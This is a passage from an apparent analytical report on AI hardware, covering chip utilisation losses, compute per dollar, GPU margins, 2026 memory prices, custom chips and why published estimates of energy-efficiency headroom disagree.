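Number formats complicate comparisons further, because MFU measures speed relative to the peak for the format in use. During a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, NVIDIA's engineers at times switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16 bits only. FLOP/s per GPU stayed roughly constant, so MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. The higher peak rates of the 4- and 8-bit formats apparently added little speed in that run. Lower utilisation can therefore cancel some of the gains in peak FLOP/J.

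Communication is one of the main reasons for low utilisation. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange weights and intermediate results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of one common method at 10% to 15% of the time on 64 GPUs. Another method, pipelining, gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. The later groups wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones at the end. With p groups and a batch split into m parts, the idle share is

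(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four groups, this is 25% for 9 parts and 15% for 17, which matches the guide's range of 15% to 25%. Software can split batches more finely, overlap communication with arithmetic, and place each job on neighbouring machines. According to the guide, random placement on a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower.

Equipment failures waste further time, since a run has to restart from its last saved state and get back up to speed. Counting this warm-up lowers Reflection AI's MFU from 21% to 18%, so perfect recovery would improve it by a factor of 1.17. Some losses come from simple mistakes. In one robotics project at NVIDIA, removing a forgotten debugging setting raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

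Software can do little about the chip's power limit. Pedersen and colleagues ran large 16-bit matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, which lowers its clock speed to control power and temperature. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz assumed in the chip's specified peak performance. At that average speed, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak even if its matrix circuits had been busy in every cycle.

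### Reinforcement learning and text generation

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. The answers vary widely in length, so most chips finish early and wait for the few that are still generating very long answers. *TAILROLL* (2026) finds that, across several workloads, generating answers takes 50% to 76% of each training step, and the chips that do it are idle for 17% to 57% of that time. *TIDE* (2026) finds that idle chips and chips running inefficiently small batches together waste 17% to 40% of the GPU time in each step. Eliminating that waste would speed up training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

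GPUs can be idle even longer when a model uses outside tools. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that they can be idle for more than half of the total time when a tool, such as a search system, responds slowly.

Better scheduling can recover much of this loss. Reflection AI trained Beam asynchronously on 10,500 GB300 GPUs, so the chips updating the model did not have to wait for every answer. *TAILROLL* points out that under asynchronous training, some of the chips generating answers still sit idle while the last answers in a group finish, and it moves unfinished answers to less busy chips.

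A chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, but it mostly waits for memory when it generates new tokens for users. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs running the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6. With 100 simultaneous users and contexts of about 8,000 tokens, its formulas imply that arithmetic takes only 3% to 5% as long as reading memory. Real systems also fall short of their specified memory bandwidth. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model and estimated that the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes delays in communication between chips.

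Software can reduce these waits. Besides using larger batches, the server can process new prompts while it waits for memory. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed while memory is the bottleneck, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With all of these methods, the server must still read each user's KV cache, so long contexts still require better memory.

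### How much remains to be gained

None of the three factors can exceed 1 unless a server draws less than its chips' rated power, so the largest possible gain from improving each factor is 1 divided by its current value. The table starts from the H100 example and uses the server's rated power in one case and its measured power in the other.

| Improvement | Gain, rated power | Gain, measured power |
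|---|---|---|
| AI chips use all the equipment power | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| PUE falls from 1.25 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Utilisation rises from 35% to 100% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| All three | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The total possible gain is 0.7 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. If the chip cannot sustain more than 74% of its peak, the gain calculated from measured power drops to a factor of 3.7. Operators that start from lower utilisation have more to gain. With the same measured server power, the maximum gain is a factor of about 8 at an MFU of 21% and about 16, slightly more than one order of magnitude, at 11%, although servers used so poorly would probably draw less power.

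The achievable gain is smaller. In the H100 example, matching Google's PUE and raising MFU to 50%, the top of the healthy range, would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.6. If MFU started at 21%, reaching the same targets would improve efficiency by a factor of 2.7.

An operator can make these gains only once. Better transistors and circuits can raise peak FLOP/J repeatedly, but a data centre that has eliminated its cooling overhead cannot save any more energy on cooling. Even the full factor of five equals less than five years of progress at the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips.

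Part of the gain from higher utilisation also overlaps with the headroom in memory. When a chip generates text at a few percent of its peak, it is mostly waiting for data, and the earlier ceilings for generation already include the energy of moving that data. Multiplying those ceilings by the inverse of utilisation would count the same improvement twice.

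## Compute per dollar

Electricity is only a small part of what AI computation costs today. Most of the money goes on the chips and the equipment around them, so headroom in energy efficiency does not translate directly into headroom in price. The cost of one operation is

cost per FLOP = (hardware and facility cost) / (lifetime × delivered FLOP/s) + (electricity price) / (delivered FLOP/J)

The first term is the purchase price divided by the number of operations the equipment performs before its owner retires it. The second is the price of a joule divided by the number of operations the equipment performs per joule.

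### An H100 over five years

Ho and colleagues worked through an example with 2023 prices. An H100 cost $30,000, drew 700 watts and would stay useful for about five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US industrial customers paid, it would use about $3,000 of electricity over its life. At its peak 16-bit rate, it would perform 1.6e23 operations in that time. The hardware therefore costs 1.9e-19 dollars per FLOP and the electricity costs 2.0e-20, so one dollar buys about 4.7e18 FLOP.

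The table shows how the cost of a fixed amount of computation changes if efficiency rises 207-fold (the factor derived earlier for CMOS), if hardware becomes free, or if both happen.

| Change | Hardware | Electricity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $3,000 | 1 |
| 207 times the efficiency, same hardware price per FLOP/s | $30,000 | $14.50 | 1.1 |
| 207 times the efficiency, same hardware price per watt | $145 | $14.50 | 207 |
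| Free hardware, same efficiency | $0 | $3,000 | 11 |
| Free hardware and 207 times the efficiency | $0 | $14.50 | 2,300 |

Better efficiency alone barely lowers the total cost of computation. The cost falls 207-fold only if each new chip does more arithmetic within the same power and sells for the same price per watt. If the hardware were also free, the cost would fall by another factor of 11, bringing the price headroom to about 2,300-fold, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. A dollar would then buy about 1e22 16-bit FLOP.

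The factor of 11 is an extreme case because it assumes that chips, servers and buildings cost nothing compared with the power they use. Ho and colleagues argued that the price of energy limits how cheap computation can get, however cheap the hardware becomes, but they did not predict that hardware costs would fall this far. The 207-fold gain is also an upper limit, not a forecast. If efficiency rose only 3.2- to 4.2-fold, as 12 years of foundry improvements at the current rate would allow, the total gain would be at most 35- to 46-fold, even with free hardware.

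The example counts only the chip. With the measured server power and the PUE of 1.25 from the previous section, each H100 accounts for about 1.24 kilowatts, or $5,400 of electricity over five years. At that power, free hardware would increase compute per dollar by a factor of 6.5 rather than 11. Including the cost of the servers and network raises the factor again, to about 10 if they add $20,000 per GPU.

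### Hardware prices per gigawatt

Hardware has recently become more expensive relative to power. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Running a gigawatt at full power for five years costs $4.4 billion in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If customers paid only for NVIDIA's products and electricity, making the hardware free would cut their five-year costs by a factor of 5 for Hopper, 7 for Blackwell and 10 for Rubin.

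Higher prices have offset much of Rubin's gain in efficiency. NVIDIA's revenue per gigawatt rises 1.6-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, while peak FP4 operations per joule rise 1.4- to 2.3-fold, depending on the Blackwell chip and Rubin power figure used. Rubin therefore provides only 0.9 to 1.5 times Blackwell's peak FP4 rate per dollar paid to NVIDIA, and its 16-bit rate per dollar is lower than Blackwell's. This partly supports Dettmers's claim that performance per cost has stalled, at least at equal precision. But the Rubin revenue figure also includes more CPUs, network equipment and Groq chips, some of which customers would previously have bought from other companies.

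Cost per token can fall much faster than cost per FLOP. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 generation, at 1/35 the cost per token. With 1.6 times the hardware revenue per megawatt, a 30-fold gain in throughput per megawatt would lower hardware cost per token only 19-fold, so the two claims probably refer to different configurations or workloads.

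### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined peak performance of all chips sold, across 24 models, by total spending on them in constant 2025 dollars, so the best-selling chips count most. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites an older estimate that GPU speed per dollar grew by 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

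Epoch AI compares chips with different number formats by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6e16 bit-operations per second. Its 8-bit rate is twice as high, so the result is the same. This measure therefore doesn't increase when a chip's speed rises only in proportion to the reduction in bits. The B300 performs 4e16 bit-operations per second at 16 or 8 bits but 6e16 at FP4, because its FP4 rate is three times its 8-bit rate. Epoch AI's figures appear to use the higher value.

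The table gives averages calculated from its chip-by-chip data, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Average compute per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose 2% from the quarter before. The next large increase would have to come from Rubin, which NVIDIA began shipping in volume only in August 2026.

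The 49% annual rate therefore reflects one change of generation more than a steady trend. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, or 40% a year. The fitted rate of 49% is higher because the series is S-shaped, and a line fitted to such a curve is steeper than a line joining its endpoints.

The gain in compute per dollar also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's ratios imply a price of about $42,000 for each GPU in a GB300 system, 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price. At that price, the newer chip offers 2.3 times as many bit-operations per dollar, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations. If each chip uses its narrowest format and every operation counts equally regardless of width, the gain is 4.7-fold. These figures all use peak rates, and Epoch AI cautions that performance per dollar on a real workload can be very different.

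The same price can be used to update the headroom estimate. Five years of electricity for a B300 at its rated 1,400 watts cost about $6,100, so free hardware would increase compute per dollar by a factor of 8. The B300's efficiency is about 160 times below the CMOS ceiling at 16 bits and 440 times below it at FP4. Multiplying these factors gives a price headroom of about 1,300 at 16 bits and 3,500 at FP4.

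### Margins and manufacturing cost

A large part of a GPU's price is profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the chip's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%, which implies a selling price of around $32,000.

| Component of a B200 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
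| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Two logic dies | $930 | 15% |
| Packaging failures, power delivery, board, assembly and testing | $1,500 | 23% |

The last two rows follow from inputs that Epoch AI published. It puts the price of a 12-inch silicon wafer at $17,000. Each wafer fits roughly 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, and if 57% of them work, each working die costs about $460. The dies and memory then go into a shared package. Epoch AI estimates that 65% to 95% of packages pass their tests, and the dies and memory in a failed package are lost.

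Manufacturers can still learn to waste less, but raising the share of good packages from 80% to 95% would save only about $760 per chip, which is 12% of the manufacturing cost and 2% of the selling price. A newer process that doubled the wafer price would add about $1,200 to the cost of making each chip, including the dies lost in failed packages, or less than 4% of the selling price.

Lower margins could reduce prices much more. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%. NVIDIA reported a lower margin across all its products, 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because most Blackwell revenue comes from trays and boards, which probably have lower margins than the chips alone.

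At a gross margin of 75%, selling at production cost would cut NVIDIA's prices by a factor of four. NVIDIA could not go that far, because it also has to pay for research, software and administration. In the same quarter, its operating profit was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, so at constant sales volume it could cut prices by a factor of three before losing money. In the H100 example, this would lower the chip's price to $10,000 and the total cost from $33,000 to $13,000, giving 2.5 times as much compute per dollar.

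TSMC and the memory makers also earn margins, which are part of NVIDIA's production costs. Competition could reduce margins at each stage, particularly if slower progress gave rivals time to catch up, but eliminating a margin would lower prices only once.

### Custom chips

Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times. NVIDIA's GB300 offers 2.3 times.

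These ratios overstate the custom chips' compute per dollar relative to NVIDIA's GPUs because the prices are measured differently. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Epoch AI uses what customers pay. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so for their chips Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That price includes the partners' margins but not the margin Google or Amazon earns from renting out the chips. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, but the data do not yet include those sales.

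Pricing both chips at cost reverses the ranking. A B200 delivers about 6.3e12 bit-operations per second per dollar of its $6,400 manufacturing cost, while the TPU v6e delivers 3.6e12 per dollar of Google's procurement cost. This comparison slightly favors the B200, because Google's cost includes a partner's profit. The B200 is also newer and has an FP4 mode. Still, the comparison suggests that the TPU's advantage comes from its price rather than a better design.

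Companies large enough to design their own chips save money by doing so. If the industry's average performance per dollar matched that of a TPU v6e, it would rise 2.5-fold. But most of that gain comes from avoiding NVIDIA's margin, so a forecast that treats custom chips and falling margins as separate gains would count most of it twice.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory has become the largest and fastest-growing part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of component spending on the major designers' chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Supply partly explains this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

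The shortage then spread to ordinary memory. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 45% to 50% in one quarter. Contract prices were at record highs by July 2026, when TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) predicted a further rise of 13% to 18% in the third quarter.

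HBM prices have been slower to rise than server memory prices because suppliers set them in annual contracts, as Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) explains. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server memory. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected that to fall to one to two times as much by the end of 2026. By the first quarter of 2026, ordinary server modules earned more per wafer than HBM, according to TrendForce, so buyers may have to pay more under the 2027 contracts to keep manufacturers making HBM.

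The effect of higher HBM prices on GPU prices depends on how much of the increase NVIDIA absorbs. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $3,600 more to make, including memory lost in failed packages. The selling price would rise by 11% if NVIDIA passed on only that amount, and by 57% if it kept its 80% margin.

NVIDIA appears to be absorbing part of the increase in memory costs and passing the rest on to customers. In August 2026 it described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and told investors that its gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027. It expected the margin to settle at 72% to 73% after price increases took effect early in 2027. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company repeated the 71% to 72% forecast in November. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8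 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the new prices to rising costs.

More expensive memory also makes GPU margins a smaller part of an AI server's cost. TrendForce (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that GPUs once made up more than 80% of that cost but will make up only roughly 40% in the next generation. If so, halving GPU prices would reduce the cost of a next-generation server by about 20% instead of 40%.

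TrendForce reports that the memory shortage may last through 2028, so performance per dollar could grow more slowly than chip specifications suggest for at least two more years. New memory factories should eventually relieve the shortage, which doesn't change the physical limits.

### Longer service life

Owners retire chips partly because better ones appear. On cost alone, replacing a working chip is worthwhile once its electricity costs more per operation than a new chip's total cost, including the purchase price. Electricity is about one-eleventh of the H100's total cost, so the total cost per operation of new chips must fall to one-eleventh of the H100's. If compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, this takes six years, close to the five-year life that Ho and colleagues assumed. At 10% to 13% a year, the rate that new manufacturing processes alone provide, it takes 20 to 25 years.

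Slower progress would therefore lower costs in one respect, because owners could spread the purchase price over more years. The table applies this to the H100 example, and its last two columns add an assumed interest rate of 10%, because money tied up in a chip for 20 years could have earned a return elsewhere.

| Service life | Cost per year | Gain | Cost per year with interest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
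| 5 years | $6,600 | 1 | $8,500 | 1 |
| 10 years | $3,600 | 1.8 | $5,500 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | $2,100 | 3.1 | $4,100 | 2.1 |

The chips would also have to last that long, and the table excludes repair costs. If a site cannot get a larger grid connection, an old chip uses power that a more efficient one could use, so the owner may replace it long before its electricity costs justify doing so.

### Buildings and electricity

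Buildings last much longer than chips, so the formula should spread their cost over a longer lifetime. NVIDIA expects a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, to support several generations of hardware over 20 years, with about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation. If construction costs $10 billion per gigawatt and the building lasts 20 years, each five-year generation of hardware accounts for $2.5 billion of construction, compared with $40 billion for NVIDIA's products and $4.4 billion for electricity. Halving construction costs would reduce the total by less than 3%.

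Cheaper electricity makes little difference now for the same reason. If the price fell from 10 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the total cost of the H100 example would drop by less than 5%. The price of electricity matters more as hardware gets cheaper, and if hardware were free, halving that price would double the computation a dollar buys.

### Combining the gains

Margins, manufacturing costs and service life all affect the first term of the formula, so changing all three cannot save more than free hardware would. The table applies these changes in turn to a B200 rated at 1,200 watts, leaving out servers, buildings and interest.

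| Cumulative change | Hardware cost per five years | Electricity | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present price | $32,000 | $5,300 | 1 |
| Chip sells at manufacturing cost | $6,400 | $5,300 | 3.2 |
| Service life doubles to ten years | $3,200 | $5,300 | 4.4 |
| Manufacturing cost halves | $1,600 | $5,300 | 5.4 |
| Electricity price halves | $1,600 | $2,600 | 8.8 |

If hardware were free and electricity stayed at its present price, compute per dollar would rise by a factor of 7.1. The first three changes would already give a factor of 5.4, although the first is unrealistic because chip designers have to recover their development costs. If the hardware price fell only threefold, to about $10,700, and service life doubled, the gain would be a factor of 3.5. Electricity would then account for half the cost of computation, compared with 14% at present, and further gains in energy efficiency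 would lower that cost even if hardware stopped getting cheaper.

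## Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates of how much further AI hardware can improve range from almost nothing to a factor of 1e20. The table lists the main ones, roughly from largest to smallest. Few contradict one another outright, because they measure different things from different starting points.

| Estimate | Date | Ceiling or expected gain | Baseline | Scope | Kind of claim | Headroom |
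|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Photons = Tokens* | 2026 | Thermodynamic minimum per token | About 1.8 J per token | Any physics, counting only the output | Physical bound | 1e19–1e20 |
| Forethought | 2025 | 3e19 8-bit FLOP/J | 1e13 FLOP/J | Arithmetic on any machine that erases bits | Physical bound | 3 million |
| US Department of Energy | 2022 | 1,000-fold in 20 years | Microelectronics of 2022 | Chips, systems and software | Target | 1,000 |
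| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | 1e3–1e5 times the Landauer limit | 1e5–1e6 times the limit | Digital computers, per erased bit | Forecast | 1–1,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | 4.7e15 FP4/J | H100, 1.4e12 FP16/J | CMOS arithmetic with short wires | Uncertain upper bound | 207 |
| Veedrac | 2021 | Denser and stacked transistors | GPUs of 2021 | Transistor density | Extrapolation | 20–100 |
| *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* | 2026 | Gain over 10–20 years | 28-nanometre CMOS of 2020 | Analog and in-memory chips | Forecast | 10–100 |
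| NVIDIA | 2026 | Tokens per megawatt on Rubin | GB200 system | One model on a whole system | Vendor's comparison | Up to 10 |
| Dally | 2024 | Further design gains | Chips of 2024 | Precision, sparsity and data movement | Expert judgement | 10 |
| Frank and Edwards | 2023 | Roadmap to the mid-2030s | CMOS of the early 2020s | Conventional logic with its wires | Forecast | 2–12 |
| Dettmers | 2025 | None given | GPUs of 2025 | Performance per cost | Forecast | Almost none |

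Some other published figures depend on these. Forethought also gives a gain of about two orders of magnitude "within the current paradigm", and the economic model *GATE* uses a ceiling of 5e15 FLOP/J. Both numbers come from Ho and colleagues, so their agreement adds no evidence.

### Converting between number formats

The CMOS ceiling is for 4-bit operations, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Anyone who compares the two has to decide how many 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

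| Conversion rule | Ceiling at 16 bits (FLOP/J) | Headroom over the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7e15 | 3,400 |
| Energy proportional to bit width | 1.2e15 | 840 |
| Energy proportional to the square of bit width | 2.9e14 | 207 |

Leaving out the conversion is a mistake. The choice between the other two rules is harder. Ho and colleagues chose the square rule because a multiplier pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other. But a floating-point unit also aligns, adds and rescales numbers and handles exponents. *TransDot* (2026) describes a circuit for FP16, FP8 and FP4 in which the multiplier takes up only about a third of the layout and these other tasks take up most of the rest. In simulation, the circuit uses 1.80 picojoules per operation at FP16, 0.84 at FP8 and 0.41 at FP4. Going from FP16 to FP4 therefore cuts energy by a factor of 4.4, much closer to the linear rule's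 4 than to the square rule's 16. A circuit built only for 4-bit numbers would probably save more, since this one shares its hardware between formats and keeps its running sums in 32 bits.

Commercial chips also fall short of the square rule. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured 1,930 TFLOP/s at FP16 on a B200, 3,851 at FP8 and 7,700 at FP4, so speed doubled each time the width halved. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a consumer Blackwell chip drew about 47 watts in an FP8 test and 17 in an FP4 test. The ratio of 2.8 falls between the linear rule's 2 and the square rule's 4, but it is weak evidence because the software ran the FP4 test through instructions meant for wider numbers.

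The square rule also overstates the width of the multiplication, because a floating-point unit multiplies only the significands (the digits of the two numbers) and adds the exponents. Significands have 11 bits in FP16 and 8 in BF16, so the multiplier needs 121 bit pairings for FP16 and 64 for BF16. The 4-bit integer multiplier used for the CMOS ceiling needs 16. By that count, a 16-bit multiplication takes 7.6 times as much work as a 4-bit one in FP16 and 4 times as much in BF16. The headroom over the H100 is then about 440 for FP16 or 840 for BF16, before any allowance for exponents. The converted figure of 207 therefore looks low, which offsets some of the optimistic assumptions elsewhere in the model.

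A chip with native FP4 support needs no conversion. The table takes the FP4 rates and power ratings for the B200 and B300 from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

| Chip | FP4/J | Headroom to 4.7e15 FP4/J |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8.3e12 | 560 |
| B300 | 1.1e13 | 440 |
| Rubin | 1.5–1.9e13 | 240–310 |

The upper value for Rubin may be more accurate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, NVIDIA has raised the chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

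All three chips seem further from the ceiling than the H100, whose headroom is 207, although they are newer and more efficient. This happens because the square rule treats the H100 as if it could perform 16 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, or 2.3e13 FP4/J, which is more than Rubin achieves. Under the linear rule, the H100 would reach only 5.7e12 FP4/J, and the headroom would shrink from 840 for the H100 to 560, 440 and then 240–310 for the newer chips. Comparing the chips at 16 bits also avoids the problem, since Rubin's headroom there is 130–170.

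### Differences in scope

Among estimates that use FLOP/J, Forethought's thermodynamic ceiling and the industry roadmaps differ most. The table starts from the thermodynamic calculation and adds one assumption at a time, using 8-bit operations and Rubin throughout. The last two rows use the square rule.

| Assumption | Ceiling (8-bit FLOP/J) | Headroom over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits erased per operation, at the Landauer limit | 3.5e19 | 3.6–4.6 million |
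| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient multiplier | 6.8e17 | 70,000–90,000 |
| 60 k_BT of heat per erasure, for reliability | 7.9e15 | 810–1,040 |
| CMOS transistors and wires at their estimated best | 1.2e15 | 120–155 |
| Wires and voltage from the IRDS roadmap | 6e13 | 6–8 |

The value in the final row falls within Frank and Edwards' range of 2 to 12. Four changes in what the machine has to do and how manufacturers build it therefore account for nearly six orders of magnitude of apparent disagreement.

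These figures still cover only arithmetic. If we include HBM at its present energy per bit, the 4-bit headroom over Rubin drops from 240–310x to 11–14x for training, and to about 1x for generating text with a long context.

Measuring the baseline in a working data centre, by contrast, raises the headroom estimate. The H100 example delivered 2.8e11 useful FLOP/J after losses in the server, the building and the software. Dividing the 16-bit ceiling by that figure gives a headroom of about 1,000 instead of 207, because the ceiling assumes a perfectly used chip while the baseline includes those losses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* similarly uses 1e12 FLOP/J for real workloads in 2026. Forethought's ceiling is 7.5 orders of magnitude above that figure, one more than Forethought found using peak performance as its baseline.

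Measuring headroom per dollar instead of per unit of energy can make an estimate smaller or larger. The same 207-fold gain in energy efficiency raises compute per dollar by a factor of 1.1 if the price of hardware per FLOP/s stays the same, and by a factor of 2,300 if hardware becomes free.

### Bounds, forecasts, targets and advertisements

A physical limit rules out anything above it but doesn't show that engineers will get close to it. Ho and colleagues' simulation implies a 50% chance that the limit lies below a further 207-fold gain. They infer from this a 50% chance that improvement will cease after a gain of that size, but manufacturers could stop well short of the limit because further progress costs too much. If chips remain conventional CMOS, the chance that improvement ends before a 207-fold gain should therefore be above 50%.

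The Department of Energy's 1,000-fold figure is a target rather than a forecast. It does not conflict with a 207-fold ceiling, because software and new kinds of devices can count towards the target.

Vendors compare products with each other, not with a ceiling on performance. NVIDIA's claim of a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt is based on two of its own products running Kimi K2 Thinking with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. The advertised gain rises to 35-fold for trillion-parameter models when customers add racks of Groq chips. Such comparisons can also mix number formats. NVIDIA describes the B300's 15 PFLOP/s as 7.5 times the H100's rate, but the B300 figure is for FP4 and the H100 figure is for FP8. At equal precision, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast.

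### How a wrong figure spreads

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, cites Ho and colleagues for a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. That is about 30 times the limit Ho and colleagues actually gave at 16 bits and 470 times their limit at 4 bits.

The number may come from a 2019 article by Marinella and Agarwal that the review also cites. Or it may come from a table by Ho and colleagues of energy use in existing hardware, which lists about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and up to 100 for switching a single gate. If so, the review wrongly presents a description of present chips as a limit on future ones.

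The mistake affects the conclusion. The review lists the H100 at its sparse 8-bit rate of 5.65 trillion operations per joule, or 177 femtojoules per operation, which would leave less than a factor of two before the floor. At the dense rate, each operation takes 354 femtojoules, more than 400 times the 8-bit CMOS limit of 0.85 femtojoules. The same table lists Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip made in a 7-nanometre process, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules per operation, which is already below the supposed floor.

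Errors in the baseline can be just as misleading. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists the B200 at 4e13 sparse FP4 operations per joule and Rubin at 2.5e13, which makes the newer chip look less efficient. The B200's specifications imply only about 1.7e13. With that correction, Rubin is roughly 1.5 times as efficient as the B200.

### Whether the FLOP is a good unit

Much of this confusion arises because the amount of work in a FLOP depends on the width of the numbers involved. One remedy is to weight each operation by its width in bits, as Epoch AI does in its price data and the US government does in its export rules for AI chips. From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed in each chip's best format rises 18-fold if all operations count equally, 8.8-fold if they are weighted in proportion to their width, and 4-fold if they are weighted by the square of their width.

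Even operations on inputs of the same width can involve different amounts of work. In one test by Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, the B200 multiplied 16-bit numbers half as fast when it added up the products in 32 bits instead of 16.

FLOP/s figures also leave out data movement. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that storing the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in FP4 instead of FP16 doubled the B200's output in tokens per second, although the chip's peak arithmetic rate is four times as high in FP4. The activations stayed in FP8, so the chip could not have reached the full fourfold gain. Supercomputers show a larger effect. *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators* (Shankar and Reuther, 2022) found that the machines it compared performed 13 to 193 times as many operations per second on Linpack, a benchmark of dense matrix arithmetic, as on HPCG, which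 reads memory in less convenient patterns.

Measuring a complete task avoids some of these problems. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) describes several such measures. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by the FLOP/s per watt they sustain on Linpack. MLPerf Power records the energy that systems use to train a standard model, and researchers can also count training samples per joule. But better software improves these numbers too. Google attributed a 23-fold cut in energy per prompt to model improvements, so a headroom figure in tokens or prompts per joule would mix hardware gains with algorithmic ones.

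Shankar and Reuther propose a measure closer to the hardware, which divides the energy of an operation by the energy of one transistor switch to give the number of switches per operation. Among 28 accelerators from 2012 to 2022, this ratio ranged from 23,000 to 9.7 million. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, so its ratio would be about 148,000 if every transistor switched in every cycle. The measure separates two sources of progress, since better manufacturing lowers the energy per switch and better design lowers the number of switches. They found that the number of switches per operation did not generally fall as chips gained transistors and speed.

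*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring efficiency in bits of useful information per joule. It treats comparisons as meaningful only if they state the system boundary, noise level, time period and costs included. A similar rule for headroom estimates would require them to state the number format, the workload, the baseline chip and what the power measurement covers, which would have made most of the discrepancies described above immediately visible.

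### Disagreements that remain

Some disagreements remain even when estimates use the same format, baseline and scope. The table shows how much each one matters. The device, wire and voltage figures come from the CMOS formula with all other values at their midpoints, and the memory figures come from the earlier comparison of HBM with stacked DRAM.

| Open question | Values compared | Effect on the estimate |
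|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 1 or 100 electronvolts | 45-fold |
| Wire length and capacitance | Central case or present wires | 8.5-fold |
| Memory energy | 0.7 or 6.9 pJ per bit | 3.5-fold for training, 10-fold for long contexts |
| Supply voltage | 0.2 or 0.5 volts | 3-fold |

These factors interact, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. Lower voltage, for instance, saves more energy when wires are long.

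There is more practical evidence about voltage than about the other questions, since Intel's mining chip already runs well below 0.5 volts, though mining is an unusually favourable task. For memory, the main uncertainty is whether manufacturers can keep DRAM cool enough to stack it on a fast processor.

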